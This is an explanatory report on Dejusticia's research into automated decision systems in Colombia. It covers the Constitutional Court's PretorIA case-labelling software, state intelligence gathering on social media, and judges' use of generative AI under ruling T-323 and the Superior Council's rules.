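# Dejusticia's research on artificial intelligence and automated decisions in the Colombian state

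## Dejusticia and the Colombian state's use of algorithms

Dejusticia (the Center for the Study of Law, Justice and Society) is a research centre in Bogotá that works on human rights and the rule of law in Colombia and elsewhere in the global South. Some of its research is about the software that public bodies use when they deal with people. Its researchers have studied PretorIA, the Constitutional Court's system for sorting rights cases, and how judges and court employees use ChatGPT and similar tools. They have also followed a dispute over the source code of CoronApp, a government health app from the COVID-19 pandemic.

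### The organisation and its technology team

Eight lawyers and academics founded Dejusticia in 2005, among them Rodrigo Uprimny, Catalina Botero and César Rodríguez Garavito. It set up its own publishing house in 2009 and a litigation department in 2016. These details come from García Báez (2023), *Apoyo de investigación en la línea de Tecnología, Transparencia y Derechos Humanos*, a law thesis about an internship at the centre. García Báez describes the model as *investigación-acción*, or action research. Staff study a problem, propose a policy, and then campaign for it. They also train activists and bring strategic lawsuits, chosen because a ruling could change practice well beyond the parties. So the same organisation may document a practice, recommend a rule against it and argue for that rule in court. Its studies are best read as research by an advocate that states its position openly.

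The technology, transparency and human rights team is broadly concerned with access to public information, which it treats as a basic condition of democracy, and with how technology affects rights in a very unequal society. Artificial intelligence is only one part of this work. During García Báez's internship in 2023, the team was also working on corruption investigations by the public prosecutor and on transparency in carbon markets, and it was preparing a course with a session on algorithms and racial discrimination. Earlier publications include Dejusticia's *Communications Surveillance in Colombia*, on the gap between the state's technical capacity and the law, and a study of unequal internet access by Upegui and León Torres, in *Desigualdades digitales*. The most recent is *Digitalidad justa*, a collection of essays on digital technology and human rights edited by Guzmán Rodríguez, López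 Ochoa and Newman Pont (2026).

Daniel Ospina Celis, who trained in law and history, was the team's lead researcher on technology and access to information in 2023. That May, he and García Báez circulated a short guide to ChatGPT among Dejusticia's researchers, covering how the program works, how far to trust its answers and what it might mean for human rights. He and two colleagues also wrote a study of state power online, which dealt with the intelligence agencies.

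### Automated decisions and the law around them

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. It might recommend how an official should resolve a case, or assign appointments with no official involved. Some of these systems use AI, while others follow a fixed sequence of rules written by a programmer. The people affected may have no way of telling which kind was used.

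Lawyers also distinguish between automating a procedure and automating the decision itself. A benefits office that uses software to register applications, number them and send out notices has automated its procedure, but an official still decides who gets the benefit. If the software scores the applicants and rejects those below a threshold, the office has automated the decision, and an applicant who wants to know the reasons has to ask about the scoring. In *Controles jurídicos sobre las decisiones algorítmicas de la Administración pública*, Covilla Martínez makes this distinction when surveying Colombian administrative law. The national rules in the survey concern the automation of procedures; for algorithmic decisions, Covilla Martínez turns to international and supranational texts.

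Many systems fall between these cases. A program recommends a decision and an official signs it, so on paper a human has decided. Whether that is true in practice depends on how often the official departs from the recommendation and whether they have the time and information to do so. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough, can make the signature a formality. This matters for due process, the right to a fair procedure, which includes knowing the reasons for a decision and being able to contest it.

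People in Colombia who want to find out about such a system or challenge it mainly use two legal instruments. The first is the information request (*derecho de petición*), a formal request that a public body is legally required to answer. The second is the tutela, a fast court action created by Article 86 of the Constitution. Anyone can use it to seek protection of a fundamental right against a public authority or, in exceptional cases, a private party. People often use the two in sequence. Because the right to petition is itself a fundamental right, anyone who asks a ministry about an algorithm and gets no answer can bring a tutela. In one ruling published by the Rama Judicial, Colombia's judicial branch, a foundation had brought a tutela because a state-assets company had not answered its request of 24 August 2023. The company argued that the request had never reached its inbox.

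What a public body has to disclose depends mainly on the transparency law, Law 1712 of 2014. The law binds every public entity in every branch and at every level of the state, including the independent and oversight bodies. It also binds private companies that provide public services, for information directly related to the service. The Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo's *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025), a joint instruction from the inspector general and the ombudsman issued in September 2025, is addressed to all of these bodies and companies. For automated decision systems used by public bodies, the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* (2025), the Constitutional Court's ruling on CoronApp, requires "maximum disclosure", both in what a body publishes unprompted and in what it releases on request. The information has to be good enough for outsiders to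 examine how the tool performs. The duty is not absolute, and in each case the body must look for the measure that discloses the most without disproportionate harm to other rights and interests.

The data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, covers the personal data that go into a system. It belongs to a body of law based on *habeas data*, the constitutional right to know, update and correct the information that others hold about oneself. Colombian law classes personal data as public, private or sensitive, with progressively tighter limits on access, and treats political opinions as sensitive. Both the Constitutional Court and the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, the data regulator, have held that nobody may merge databases to build a "virtual profile" of a person without express authorisation. Taken literally, that rule would cover much ordinary data analysis. Ospina Celis and his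 co-authors acknowledge this in their intelligence study, where they call aggregation a necessary condition of digital data processing and say that changing the rule would mean reopening the data protection regime.

### Counting the systems

The best figures on how widely the Colombian state uses algorithms come from *Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos* (Public Algorithm Systems), a project at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá that keeps repositories of the systems it can identify. By May 2025 it had found 400 automated decision systems in Colombian state bodies. Of these, 125 (31%) were chatbots, some of which use AI while others run on scripted automation.

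The number of systems is a poor measure of their consequences, because a chatbot that gives out opening hours counts the same as a program that ranks applicants for a subsidy.

The total is also a minimum, because the repository can include only systems that public bodies disclose, voluntarily or on request, or that leave a trace elsewhere, such as in a contract or news report. According to slides on automated systems in the Colombian state published by the Universidad Externado de Colombia (2023), opacity is the rule, and few governments inform the public voluntarily or are obliged to do so.

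The gap is probably widest for the police and the security services. Law 1712 binds them too, but they can invoke confidentiality, and they do so unevenly. When Dejusticia's researchers asked how intelligence agents learn to collect information online, the police intelligence directorate sent them its workshop readings. The National Intelligence Directorate, the civilian agency, replied that the contents of its "Open Sources" course were secret. A researcher compiling a list of systems would face the same inconsistency, so a short list of police systems is weak evidence that the police have few.

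### Intelligence gathering on the internet and social media

Those replies come from *State Intelligence Gathering on the Internet and Social Media* (Camacho-Gutiérrez, Ospina-Celis and Upegui-Mejía, 2023), Dejusticia's closest look at the security services. The Spanish original, *Inteligencia estatal en internet y redes sociales*, appeared in December 2022 with funding from Privacy International, a campaign group.

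The starting point was a scandal in 2020, when the magazine *Semana* revealed that the National Army had compiled profiles of more than 130 people, including journalists, human rights defenders, trade unionists and members of Congress. Much of the material was freely available online. The Army used the Twitter account of a *New York Times* correspondent to work out who his followers were, where they came from and whom he talked to most. It took location data from pictures a photojournalist had posted on Instagram. It could use a third journalist's identity number to search public databases for her polling place, vehicles and traffic fines, and these led to her home address and the routes she travelled.

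To find out how common such work was, the researchers sent about a dozen information requests to intelligence agencies and read the laws and the manuals that had become public. They also asked a dozen experts for interviews, but only 20% agreed, or two or three people. The interviews are therefore limited evidence, and the study's claim that 80% of Colombian intelligence now comes from online sources is a single interviewee's estimate. The agencies' written replies are stronger evidence. They show that the police have regularly consulted online sources since at least 2014, and the Army since at least 2016. The police said that they consult anything publicly accessible and have no fixed list of sites. The civilian agency named social media, blogs, magazines and newspapers.

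The study found much less about the tools used. The interviewees did not know whether agents collect the material by hand or with software, for example by scraping (automatic copying of web pages) or through the data connections that social networks offer to programmers. The study therefore documents systematic profiling but does not establish that any agency uses an automated decision system or AI for it.

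The police also conduct cyber-patrolling, in which a cyber unit monitors open online content and records how many posts, interactions and views a topic attracts. They classify this as criminal investigation, so the intelligence rules do not apply, even though the monitoring looks much like intelligence work.

Law 1621 of 2013, the Intelligence Law, lets agencies gather information through "technical and open means" but doesn't define the phrase. It requires that the means be suitable and proportionate and that operations follow a National Intelligence Plan, whose contents are secret. The law leaves the details to each agency's manuals. The police and Army manuals that the researchers could read set no specific limits for the internet, and the civilian agency said it had no internal guidelines for open sources. The data protection law exempts intelligence databases, but its general principles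 still apply to them, and neither Congress nor the courts have spelled out how.

Supervision is also weak. The Office of the Attorney General, which the researchers describe as the data protection authority for public entities, told them it had no power to hear the matter. The congressional commission responsible for political control of intelligence had not held any sessions because of problems with its members' security clearances. Each agency has an internal centre that is supposed to remove unlawfully collected data, but citizens cannot use it to see or correct a file.

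Officers who defended the Army's profiles said that the data came from open sources, implying that reading publicly available information is not an intrusion. Camacho-Gutiérrez and colleagues answer that a post stays personal after it is published, and that people who join a public debate do not thereby expect the state to build a file on them. In 2020 the Supreme Court decided a tutela by a Twitter user whom a communications contractor for the presidency had labelled "negative". The Court held that the presidency could not process his political opinions without his consent merely because they were easy to find. The ruling supports the researchers' principle, but it concerned a government's public relations. Intelligence work never depends on consent, and the data protection law partly exempts it, so the ruling does not settle how far the principle binds intelligence agencies.

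The researchers base their proposal on the rules for communications. Colombian law lets agencies monitor the electromagnetic spectrum without targeting anyone in particular, but requires a warrant to listen to someone's conversations. They argue that sustained monitoring of one person's social media should be treated like listening to conversations, because it too produces a profile of that person's contacts, habits and beliefs. They therefore want an independent body to authorise it beforehand, after checking its purpose, necessity and duration. One objection is that tweets, unlike phone calls, are public, and the researchers accept that people expect more privacy in a messaging app than in posts to an open audience. Their argument is strongest where agents combine posts with other databases or use a fake profile to get past privacy settings, and weaker where they occasionally read a public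 page.

Dejusticia's researchers recommend that Congress adopt rules on data protection in online intelligence, limit the use of state databases, and ensure that there is a working oversight commission. They say the agencies should write precise internal instructions on what their investigators may collect and train them accordingly. The agencies should also apply Law 1712, on access to public information, consistently, and not refuse requests solely for fear that an enemy might use the answer. The researchers recommend that the rest of the government separate intelligence from cybersecurity work, so that several bodies do not watch the same users, and purge old intelligence files with the participation of civil society organisations.

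## PretorIA, the Constitutional Court's system for sorting rights cases

PretorIA is software that labels tutela judgments by subject, so that staff of Colombia's Constitutional Court can find those worth reviewing. *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) describes the system as it stood in December 2020, before the Court began using it. Both authors worked at Dejusticia. Derechos Digitales, a digital-rights organisation that was comparing public uses of AI across Latin America, directed the study.

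The researchers worked from the Court's press releases and activity reports, media interviews, contracts, memoranda of understanding, replies to information requests and phone calls with officials. They also interviewed the Court's secretary general and its technical team. Most of what they learned about the software therefore came from the people who had commissioned it or were building it. They ran no tests, and in 2020 the Court said it could not yet publish the source code because the supplier had not delivered it. The study is a good guide to how the project came about and what the Court intended, but the researchers could not measure how the system performs in daily use.

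### How the Court chooses its cases

Every judge who decides a tutela must send the file to the Constitutional Court, whether or not anyone appealed. The Court reviews a tiny share of these files, mainly to settle how judges should interpret fundamental rights. In 2019 it received 620,242 files and issued 404 tutela rulings, about one for every 1,500 files, though one ruling can resolve several cases. In 2018, according to the Court's *ABECÉ de la Acción de Tutela*, people filed 607,498 tutelas and the Court preselected 1,492 judgments for possible review.

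The Court's caseload has kept growing. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales no sustituirlas* (2026) puts the early figure at about 57,800 files a year. By 2019 the Court was receiving about 12,000 a week. In August 2026 its president, Paola Meneses, said that 5,600 were arriving each day and that clearing the backlog would take until 2028 (Semana, *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario*, 2026). Many of these cases are about health care. *Use of Tutela to Access Health Increases in Colombia* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the ombudsman counted about 312,500 health tutelas in 2025, up from 265,000 the year before.

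Each month the Court draws two of its nine magistrates to form a selection chamber. The law lets them choose cases "with no express grounds and at their sole discretion". In an order of 29 April 2022, two magistrates covered a range of about 54,300 files (Corte Constitucional, 2022).

A nine-member unit, with one person from each magistrate's office, runs the preselection of cases, and law students known as *judicantes* do much of the reading. For a promising case, they summarize the parties, the facts, the earlier decisions and the legal issue, and add their own observations. A file reaches the chamber if the unit or one of the two magistrates preselects it, or if a citizen asks for review. When the chamber turns a case down, any magistrate, the inspector general, the ombudsman or the state's legal defence agency has 15 days to "insist" that it look again.

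The Court's rules give the chamber criteria for selecting cases. Some concern the law, such as a novel subject or a lower court's disregard of precedent, and others concern the claimant, such as the urgency of protecting a right. The Court tightened these rules in 2015, after allegations that magistrate Jorge Pretelt had taken bribes to influence the selection. The chamber must now publish the criteria it used, and the Court broadcasts selection hearings on YouTube. But the magistrates still deliberate in private and do not have to justify each choice. Nobody is entitled to have a case selected or to appeal a refusal.

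### From Prometea to PretorIA

The project began with Prometea, a system that the public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires introduced in 2017. Prometea compares a new case with earlier ones, predicts the solution and can draft an opinion for the prosecutor to sign. In September 2018, Juan Corvalán, a prosecutor who also directed the University of Buenos Aires' AI laboratory, IALAB, took part in an event at Bogotá's Universidad del Rosario. There he heard about the tutela files stacked in the Court's hallways and asked to see them. By November the Court, the university and Corvalán's team had agreed to try Prometea on health cases.

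The trial ended in January 2019. IALAB announced that the system had suggested the 32 most urgent of 2,016 judgments in under two minutes, and said a person would need 96 working days for the same task. The Court's own account was more cautious and listed lessons about poor-quality data, the difficulty of processing natural language, intellectual property in the code, and variables that might introduce bias.

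Because the publicity suggested a finished product, academics and civil society groups wanted to know how the Court had acquired it. The Universidad de los Andes organised a debate that March, partly to air concerns about the pilot, according to its record of the event, *Herramientas digitales al servicio de la justicia en Colombia* (2021). But GISWatch's *Enthusiasm and complexity* (2019), a critique that draws on interviews with journalists, scholars and Court workers, reports that the questions about the data, the type of algorithm and possible bias went unanswered.

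GISWatch also questioned a claim by a promoter of the project that the Court had improved its handling of health tutelas by 900%. The figure apparently covered the time needed to generate documents but not the time spent selecting cases. Other objections concerned how the Court had chosen the developer, whether outsiders would see files about children or sexual crimes, and what would happen to the law students who train by selecting cases. Another objection, based on due process, was that a claimant could not argue against a machine's decision. It partly assumed that claimants may appeal when the Court declines to review their case, but Saavedra and Upegui, citing the Court's rules, say they cannot. GISWatch itself called the concerns about bias, opacity and privacy "largely speculative" because so little information was available.

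The Court did not adopt Prometea. Its full chamber wanted to compare alternatives, and the Court had no funds of its own for the work. The financing came from an alliance that the Universidad del Rosario had set up with businesses, including Bancolombia, the oil company Ecopetrol and the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce. The alliance invited five proposals, including ones from MIT and New York University, and chose IALAB, partly because the laboratory already knew the Court. In July 2019 a group of civil society organisations and academics led by Fundación Karisma, a digital-rights group, held a workshop with Court officials. Dejusticia took part in the workshop before it published its study.

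Private funding for a court's software raises concerns about influence. Saavedra and Upegui describe "a kind of firewall", in which the funders had no say in the design and the Court did not handle the money. They cite the Chamber of Commerce's agreement with the university, worth 388 million pesos, which gives the Chamber no role in developing the system. The agreement is reasonable evidence, but it covers only one of the funders.

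Work with the developers began in November 2019, and the Court presented PretorIA publicly on 27 July 2020. PretorIA left out Prometea's main function, prediction, and did not suggest which cases to select. Court staff and developers wrote its rules instead of using machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. Yet IALAB's website still credited PretorIA with "supervised machine learning" and with the 32 cases from the Prometea trial. The Court's president had added to the confusion earlier in 2020 by telling a newspaper, "We have to train the machine and teach it to think."

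### A health case, step by step

Suppose a mother in Pasto asks her health insurer to pay for her son's travel to a specialist in Cali, and the insurer refuses. She brings a tutela and loses, first before a local judge and then on appeal. The case and its labels are invented, but the steps follow PretorIA's 2020 design.

The court that heard the case sends the file to Bogotá, where the Constitutional Court's secretariat gives it a number. Most files have arrived electronically since July 2020. Someone has to scan those that arrive on paper, and software then converts the images into text. One module of PretorIA fetches the judgment, another extracts its text, and a third registers it for processing.

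The classifier, the core of the system, then labels the judgment. The Court's staff have decided in advance which circumstances matter, starting with health cases, and each label has a rule. A rule can combine keywords, sentence structures and the relations between them, and it can require that an expression be absent. The classifier might label the mother's judgment "child" because the text mentions a minor as the patient, and "transport refused" because a word for travel appears near a phrase about denying a service. Another label might record that the judge ruled against her. PretorIA stores the labels in a database.

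Staff see the results on a web page, where they can search by word or label and open a summary sheet that only lists the labels found in the case. They can also view statistics, such as how many of the month's judgments carry the label "transport refused". A sudden rise might point to a wider problem with insurers. A law student who searches for that label finds the mother's case, reads the judgment and writes the usual summary. The unit decides whether to preselect the case, and the two magistrates decide whether the Court will review it. If they agree to a review, a separate chamber of three magistrates rules on the travel costs. If they refuse and nobody successfully insists, the file goes back to the first court's archive.

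If the judge had written only that the family "must make its own way to Cali", the rule would find none of the expected words, so the case would not get the label and the student's search would not return it. A person who read every file would still notice the case. The mother could also ask the Court for review, if she knew that she could and asked in time.

### What Saavedra and Upegui concluded

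Saavedra and Upegui judged PretorIA mostly favourably. They found no "tangible risks to individual rights" given the functions the Court had announced, and called the system a modest initiative and a good first step.

PretorIA is fairly easy to explain because its rules are written by hand. Staff can trace a label to the words that triggered it, whereas an official who receives a risk score from a prediction tool often cannot tell how the tool produced it. Saavedra and Upegui also praised the Court for hiring a four-person technical team and for planning to wait until that team fully understood the software. They argued that Law 1712 covers information about how PretorIA works, and noted that the Court had promised to publish the source code, manuals and tutorials after launch. Publishing the labels would also help the public see what the Court considers important. However, the magistrates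 give no reasons for individual cases, so explaining a label does not show why a case was selected.

The researchers found no new intrusion on personal data, because the Court already received these files and the law does not require consent for data that judges need in their ordinary work. The labels do not depend on names, so the software should work equally well with names removed. Age, sex or ethnicity may matter, but only to show that a claimant belongs to a group with special protection. This reasoning is persuasive about the Court's own access but less convincing about health judgments, which can reveal a diagnosis even without a name. It also does not establish what the outside developers could see.

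Their sharpest criticism was of public communication. They traced much of the distrust to the way the promoters had presented an Argentine product as if it were already the Court's own system. They advise that any such project have a communications plan to tell people what the system does, how it works and how far along it is. They said less about participation. The design meetings they list for late 2019 were between the Court's team and the developers, and the July workshop took place before that work began. GISWatch had gone further, calling for public participation as a precondition for any state AI project.

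Wrong labels remained an open problem. The Court's team told the researchers that it had to compare the software's labels with ones people had assigned by hand, starting with about 2,500 judgments, and repeat the exercise periodically for as long as it used this technique. Staff could then correct a rule or drop a label that did not work. Saavedra and Upegui give no results from these comparisons. A single hit rate would not be enough anyway, because a missing label can keep a case from being noticed, while a wrongly added one wastes a few minutes of a student's time.

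They also don't say who is responsible for such a mistake. In their view, selection cannot infringe an individual's rights, because nobody is entitled to review and every claimant has already had access to two courts. But they accept that the Court's rulings sometimes protect people who never sued but are in the same situation, so a missed case can matter to many others. They therefore wanted the technical team to monitor the hit rate and the magistrates' offices to keep checking individual cases. They offer no formal list of recommendations beyond this, but they suggest ways to measure the benefit, such as timing the law students' summaries with and without the software.

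### Assistance and influence

The Court has maintained since 2019 that the system complements human work and does not replace it. Erick Rincón, dean of law at the university that managed the project, defended it similarly in 2026, telling the Universidad del Rosario magazine that PretorIA selects cases by the judge's criteria and "only supports an administrative procedure", without replacing a judge's decision. This defence is odd because, according to the 2020 account, the software selects nothing, and the Court has held that choosing tutelas is a judicial act, not an administrative one. The same article warns that decisions are being made in a "dark box" whose workings nobody can fully see. That description is too strong for hand-written rules, but it does fit the magistrates' deliberations, which are private.

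Formally, people still make the selection. But Saavedra and Upegui write that staff would now decide on the basis of the labels "instead of on the raw text", which they saw as a way to save time. Whoever writes the labels therefore influences which cases get attention, well before a magistrate sees any of them. With tens of thousands of files a month, staff have every reason to start with the cases a search returns, and automation bias could lead them to treat unlabelled cases as unimportant.

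The risk is greatest for new kinds of claims, because a rule can detect only what someone defined beforehand. Yet a novel subject is one of the Court's reasons for selecting a case. Errors might also be more common in judgments from some courts, such as those that send poor scans or use unusual wording. The 2021 study does not examine that possibility. Reading every file, or at least a regular sample of those without labels, would reduce both problems.

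### PretorIA in 2025 and 2026

The Court now uses the system. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026), a University of Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, PretorIA processes about 4,500 cases a day and works as a "trained search engine". People still review each case and make the selection by hand. A Colombian lawyer quoted in the survey said in July 2025 that PretorIA was a positive example of technology in the courts, used with caution and always as support.

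Individual review is the main safeguard against a missing label, so its thoroughness matters. In 2019 GISWatch counted fewer than 200 employees at the Court. If all of them only read tutela files, 4,500 cases a day would mean more than 22 each. The Court may have more staff today, but most of them have other work, and reviews at that pace could be cursory.

People have also continued to confuse PretorIA with Prometea since the pilot ended. The Blavatnik School of Government lists Prometea as a second system in use at the Court and says it cut the time needed to select urgent cases from 96 days to two minutes. Those figures closely match IALAB's publicity for the 2018–2019 trial, so they are not evidence of how PretorIA performs.

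Neither the Blavatnik School of Government nor the Universidad del Rosario cites a published evaluation of PretorIA's errors or reports how much time it saves. The number of tutelas has risen so much that the growing backlog does not prove the system has failed. To find out how many relevant cases it misses, the Court could have staff read a random sample of judgments without seeing PretorIA's labels, then publish how often the system missed something they found.

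## Generative AI in the hands of Colombian judges and court staff

The Constitutional Court commissioned PretorIA for a single task and hired a technical team to look after it. Judges and clerks elsewhere often choose their own tools and ask ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini for help with a case. These generative AI programs write new text on request, and they can "hallucinate", which means presenting an invented fact or ruling as fluently as a correct one.

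In chapter 2 of Dejusticia's *Digitalidad justa*, María Adelaida Ceballos Bedoya and Kelly Giraldo Viana examine what kinds of generative AI users there are among Colombia's judicial staff, and what good or harm each kind might do. Earlier research had mostly sorted the uses of AI in court by risk.

They reviewed Colombian and international rules, academic literature and existing surveys with more than 5,300 responses. Between January and May 2025, they also interviewed ten judicial staff (four tribunal magistrates, two circuit judges and four employees) and six experts. They use the interviews to interpret the surveys and build their argument, and do not present them as representative.

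The interviewees described using AI to look up the law, calculate procedural deadlines, draft arguments and transcribe hearings. Some had it generate whole orders and judgments in cases they considered simple. The appeal is understandable in a court system with a congestion rate above 50%.

### Where the figures come from

Most of the numbers come from three 2024 surveys, which Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025) analysed at the Universidad de los Andes in *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*. Two were surveys of judicial staff taking a voluntary AI course, with 1,391 responses at the start and 824 at the end. The Superior Council of the Judiciary, which administers the courts, ran the third in July 2024 and received 3,152 responses. The three surveys received 5,367 responses in total, but from at most about 4,500 of some 38,000 judicial staff, because nearly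 everyone who finished the course had also answered at the start.

Ceballos and Giraldo's figure of "at least 29%" comes from the Council's survey, in which 920 respondents (29.1%) said they had used an AI tool that made their work easier or faster. The question covered any kind of AI, but ChatGPT accounted for 38% of the tools they selected and Copilot for 20%.

Their statement that over 40% of staff had not used AI in any part of their work is less well supported. They cite a passage about people starting the course. Of those from the ordinary courts, which hear matters such as civil and criminal cases, 44% had never used AI. The share among all participants was 39.8%. A further 25.7% used AI only outside work, so about two-thirds were not using it in their jobs. The participants had signed up to learn about AI, so non-use was probably higher among their colleagues.

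Only 10.5% of new participants used AI at work daily or weekly. The share using generative AI for work rose from 26% at the start of the course to 44% at the end. However, many participants did not answer the second survey, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic.

The surveys differ on how people get access to AI. About 80% of the course participants who used AI relied on free versions, whose providers often reserve the right to reuse what people type. In the Council's survey the figure was 42%, and another 31% had licences from the judiciary. Gutiérrez and Peralta suggest that a pilot in which the Council distributed Copilot licences may explain the difference.

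All three surveys took place before the Constitutional Court and the Council set rules for generative AI. Ceballos and Giraldo expect that more people use it now.

### Three questions, four groups

Ceballos and Giraldo sort judicial staff into four groups using three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether a person has access to AI, which requires equipment, a good connection and the skills to use it. Those without access are the digitally excluded. The second is whether people with access use it, and those who don't are the reluctant. The third is whether users disclose which tool they used, for what purpose and how. Those who disclose this are the enthusiasts, and those who hide their use are the silent.

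**The enthusiasts** are often magistrates who can pay for subscriptions and training for themselves and sometimes for their staff. Their prestige protects them when an experiment goes wrong. One magistrate said her office deliberately showed its use of technology to prove that a court could be efficient in a responsible way. Her examples included software that checks whether a claim meets the procedural requirements. Such offices can reduce backlogs and give colleagues a practice to copy or criticise.

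Judges and court staff can also build systems that the Council knows little about. Ceballos and Giraldo cite 108 AI-based projects in court offices in 2024 and suggest that the Council may be unable to monitor so many. The number comes from the Council's report on its July survey, which about 8% of staff answered. Gutiérrez and Peralta count "at least nine" AI systems operating in the judiciary, so many of the 108 may have been small or unfinished. The total also gives little indication of how many cases the projects affected.

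**The silent** use AI often but tell neither colleagues nor the parties. Many are employees, or judges in small towns, with less protection if something goes wrong. Disclosure means extra paperwork and possible blame for errors, and it may lead managers to recalculate the workload of someone who has become faster. An assistant at one of the high courts called AI use an open secret and said that people who admit to it get a reputation for being too lazy to think or write. Secrecy lets staff save time while avoiding these problems, but a litigant who does not know that AI shaped a decision cannot challenge its errors, and colleagues cannot learn from them.

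**The reluctant** could use AI but rarely or never do. Some see judging as a craft, while others think careful use takes longer than doing the work themselves. One magistrate was training in generative AI but had banned it from his office because he considered court decisions too important to risk mistakes. This caution keeps the risks under discussion and protects a litigant's chance to be heard by another person. It can also prolong delays and leave courts lagging behind wealthy litigants whose lawyers use AI.

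In the surveys, 85% of the course participants who had never used AI wanted to try it, so non-use is a poor measure of reluctance. Age explains little of the variation in use. In almost every age group, about 40% of participants had never used AI, and those aged 56 to 65 were more likely to use it daily (10%) than those aged 26 to 35 (4%).

**The digitally excluded**, often in rural areas, have outdated equipment, poor connections or no training. An expert recalled a court employee at a training session saying that it all sounded very nice, but her court had no internet. Ceballos and Giraldo see no benefit in this exclusion and warn of a two-speed justice system, faster in cities and slower elsewhere.

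The evidence for the geographical gap is weaker than it looks. Ceballos and Giraldo note that almost 38% of AI users in the Council's survey were in Bogotá, Cundinamarca and Antioquia. But Bogotá and Antioquia alone accounted for a third of all respondents, so the figure does not show that staff there were much more likely to use AI. Electronic surveys also tend to miss people without a working internet connection, and nobody answered from the remote departments of Guainía, Vaupés and Vichada.

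Ceballos and Giraldo expect the groups to overlap, and they cite at least three of their ten interviewees from the courts for more than one group. The magistrate who banned AI from his office is also among the sources for the enthusiasts' excessive confidence in it. A circuit judge who compared using AI for simple tasks to taking a plane to the corner is likewise cited for both the reluctant and the enthusiasts. Another judge illustrates both the reluctant, because she remarked that things had always worked the old way, and the excluded, because her court's shared modem was so slow that she paid for her own connection. The typology works better as a list of the pressures on a person than as a way of dividing up the workforce.

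### Automation bias and discrimination

Ceballos and Giraldo discuss automation bias mainly in connection with the enthusiasts, although it can affect anyone who uses AI under pressure. Suppose a clerk has a chatbot summarise a long case file, and the judge checks every reference in the summary and finds them all correct. If the summary leaves out a witness, the judge would have to read the whole file to find the omission, and the summary would have saved little time. A chatbot that puts an expert's report into plain language creates a similar problem, because the judge may not know enough to notice a change in meaning.

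Some interviewees defended AI by saying that it makes fewer mistakes than people or is no more prejudiced. Ceballos and Giraldo accept that judges also err and discriminate, and argue that a fair comparison must treat both judges and machines as fallible. They also recognise the opposite problem, disuse, in which people reject automation even where it is more reliable than manual work. They base their argument on interviews and on research from outside Colombia, and did not test whether Colombian judges overlook more errors when AI prepares the draft.

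Ceballos and Giraldo's main evidence of algorithmic discrimination also comes from abroad. COMPAS in the United States and HART in the United Kingdom estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime, and both associated higher risk with socioeconomic and racial factors. Neither uses generative AI, as they point out. These systems show how skewed data can contribute to an unjust loss of liberty, but not whether ChatGPT produces worse drafts for some groups of Colombian litigants, and the chapter documents no case of that kind.

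### Ruling T-323: when may a judge consult ChatGPT?

The Constitutional Court first had to deal with the problem because a judge had been open about using AI. A mother in Cartagena had brought a tutela to make the health insurer of her son, who has autism, waive his fees and pay for transport to therapy. She won, and in January 2023 a labour judge upheld the decision on appeal. His judgment included legal questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5, with its answers.

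In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, issued on 2 August, the Corte Constitucional asked whether a judge or a machine had decided the appeal. It found no violation of due process because the judge had stated his position, identified the law and the precedent, and resolved the case before he used ChatGPT. He had protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data, but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. On the merits, the Court widened the transport order to cover the boy's other medical appointments.

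The reasoning depends on the sequence, which the Court inferred from the structure of the judgment. That structure is imperfect evidence because a judge could consult a chatbot first and then write the sections in the approved order. Someone who used a chatbot without disclosing it would leave even less to examine.

According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, defence lawyers in a later child sexual abuse trial found a draft conviction in the court file before closing arguments. The draft assessed the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court held that it compromised the judge's impartiality. A draft written that early without AI would have raised the same objection, but generative AI makes premature drafts much easier to produce.

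T-323 also set limits for future cases. The Corte Constitucional (2024) explained in its bulletin that the right to a "natural judge", the competent judge established by law, requires a human being. The Court listed twelve principles for judicial staff, including privacy, human control, verification and a rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. It gave the Superior Council four months to issue guidance. Two civil society groups, Karisma y El Veinte (2024), had told the Court that the case, the existing rules and Colombia's experience were far too limited a basis for judging generative AI in the courts generally. The Court answered only part of that concern by leaving the detailed rules to the Council.

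### What the Superior Council allows

The guidance came in December 2024 as the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024), which binds all judicial staff. It sorts permitted uses into three levels:

- Administrative work and general support, such as translating, comparing texts or correcting grammar.
- Uses whose results need detailed review, such as finding case law, extracting information from files, suggesting arguments or drafting procedural orders.
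- Uses that need special care over transparency, responsibility and privacy. Among them are summarising testimony, helping with the reasoning of a judgment and simulating decision scenarios in a specific case.

Other provisions restrict this list. AI must never replace the assessment of facts and evidence, the interpretation of the law or the decision itself. Staff should avoid free versions of general chatbots, and must not enter personal or confidential data into tools that keep, share or train on them. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs the decision or the maker of the program should answer for an error. The Agreement attributes every decision to the judicial official.

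For the second and third levels, staff must not use tools unless they can find out where the training data came from, how the tool processes that data and how it works. This duty looks almost impossible to meet, and Ceballos and Giraldo call it unrealistic. Read strictly, it could exclude the popular chatbots from many of the tasks that the Agreement permits.

### Do the ruling and the Agreement conflict?

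Ceballos and Giraldo think that in places they do. Their main example is the clause on simulated decision scenarios. They argue that if a judge asks AI how a case might end, the program proposes solutions and the judge implicitly delegates the reasoning to it. Automation bias could then lead the judge to adopt the simulated outcome as the decision. They raise a similar objection to using AI to help draft orders or structure arguments.

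The clause looks less permissive in context. All the permitted uses are subject to Article 8, under which staff must not use AI to weigh evidence, scrutinise facts, make value judgments or solve legal problems. Ceballos and Giraldo say that the Agreement does not specify which activities are unacceptable, but Article 8 comes close to doing so. The clause on drafting covers only procedural orders, which move a case along.

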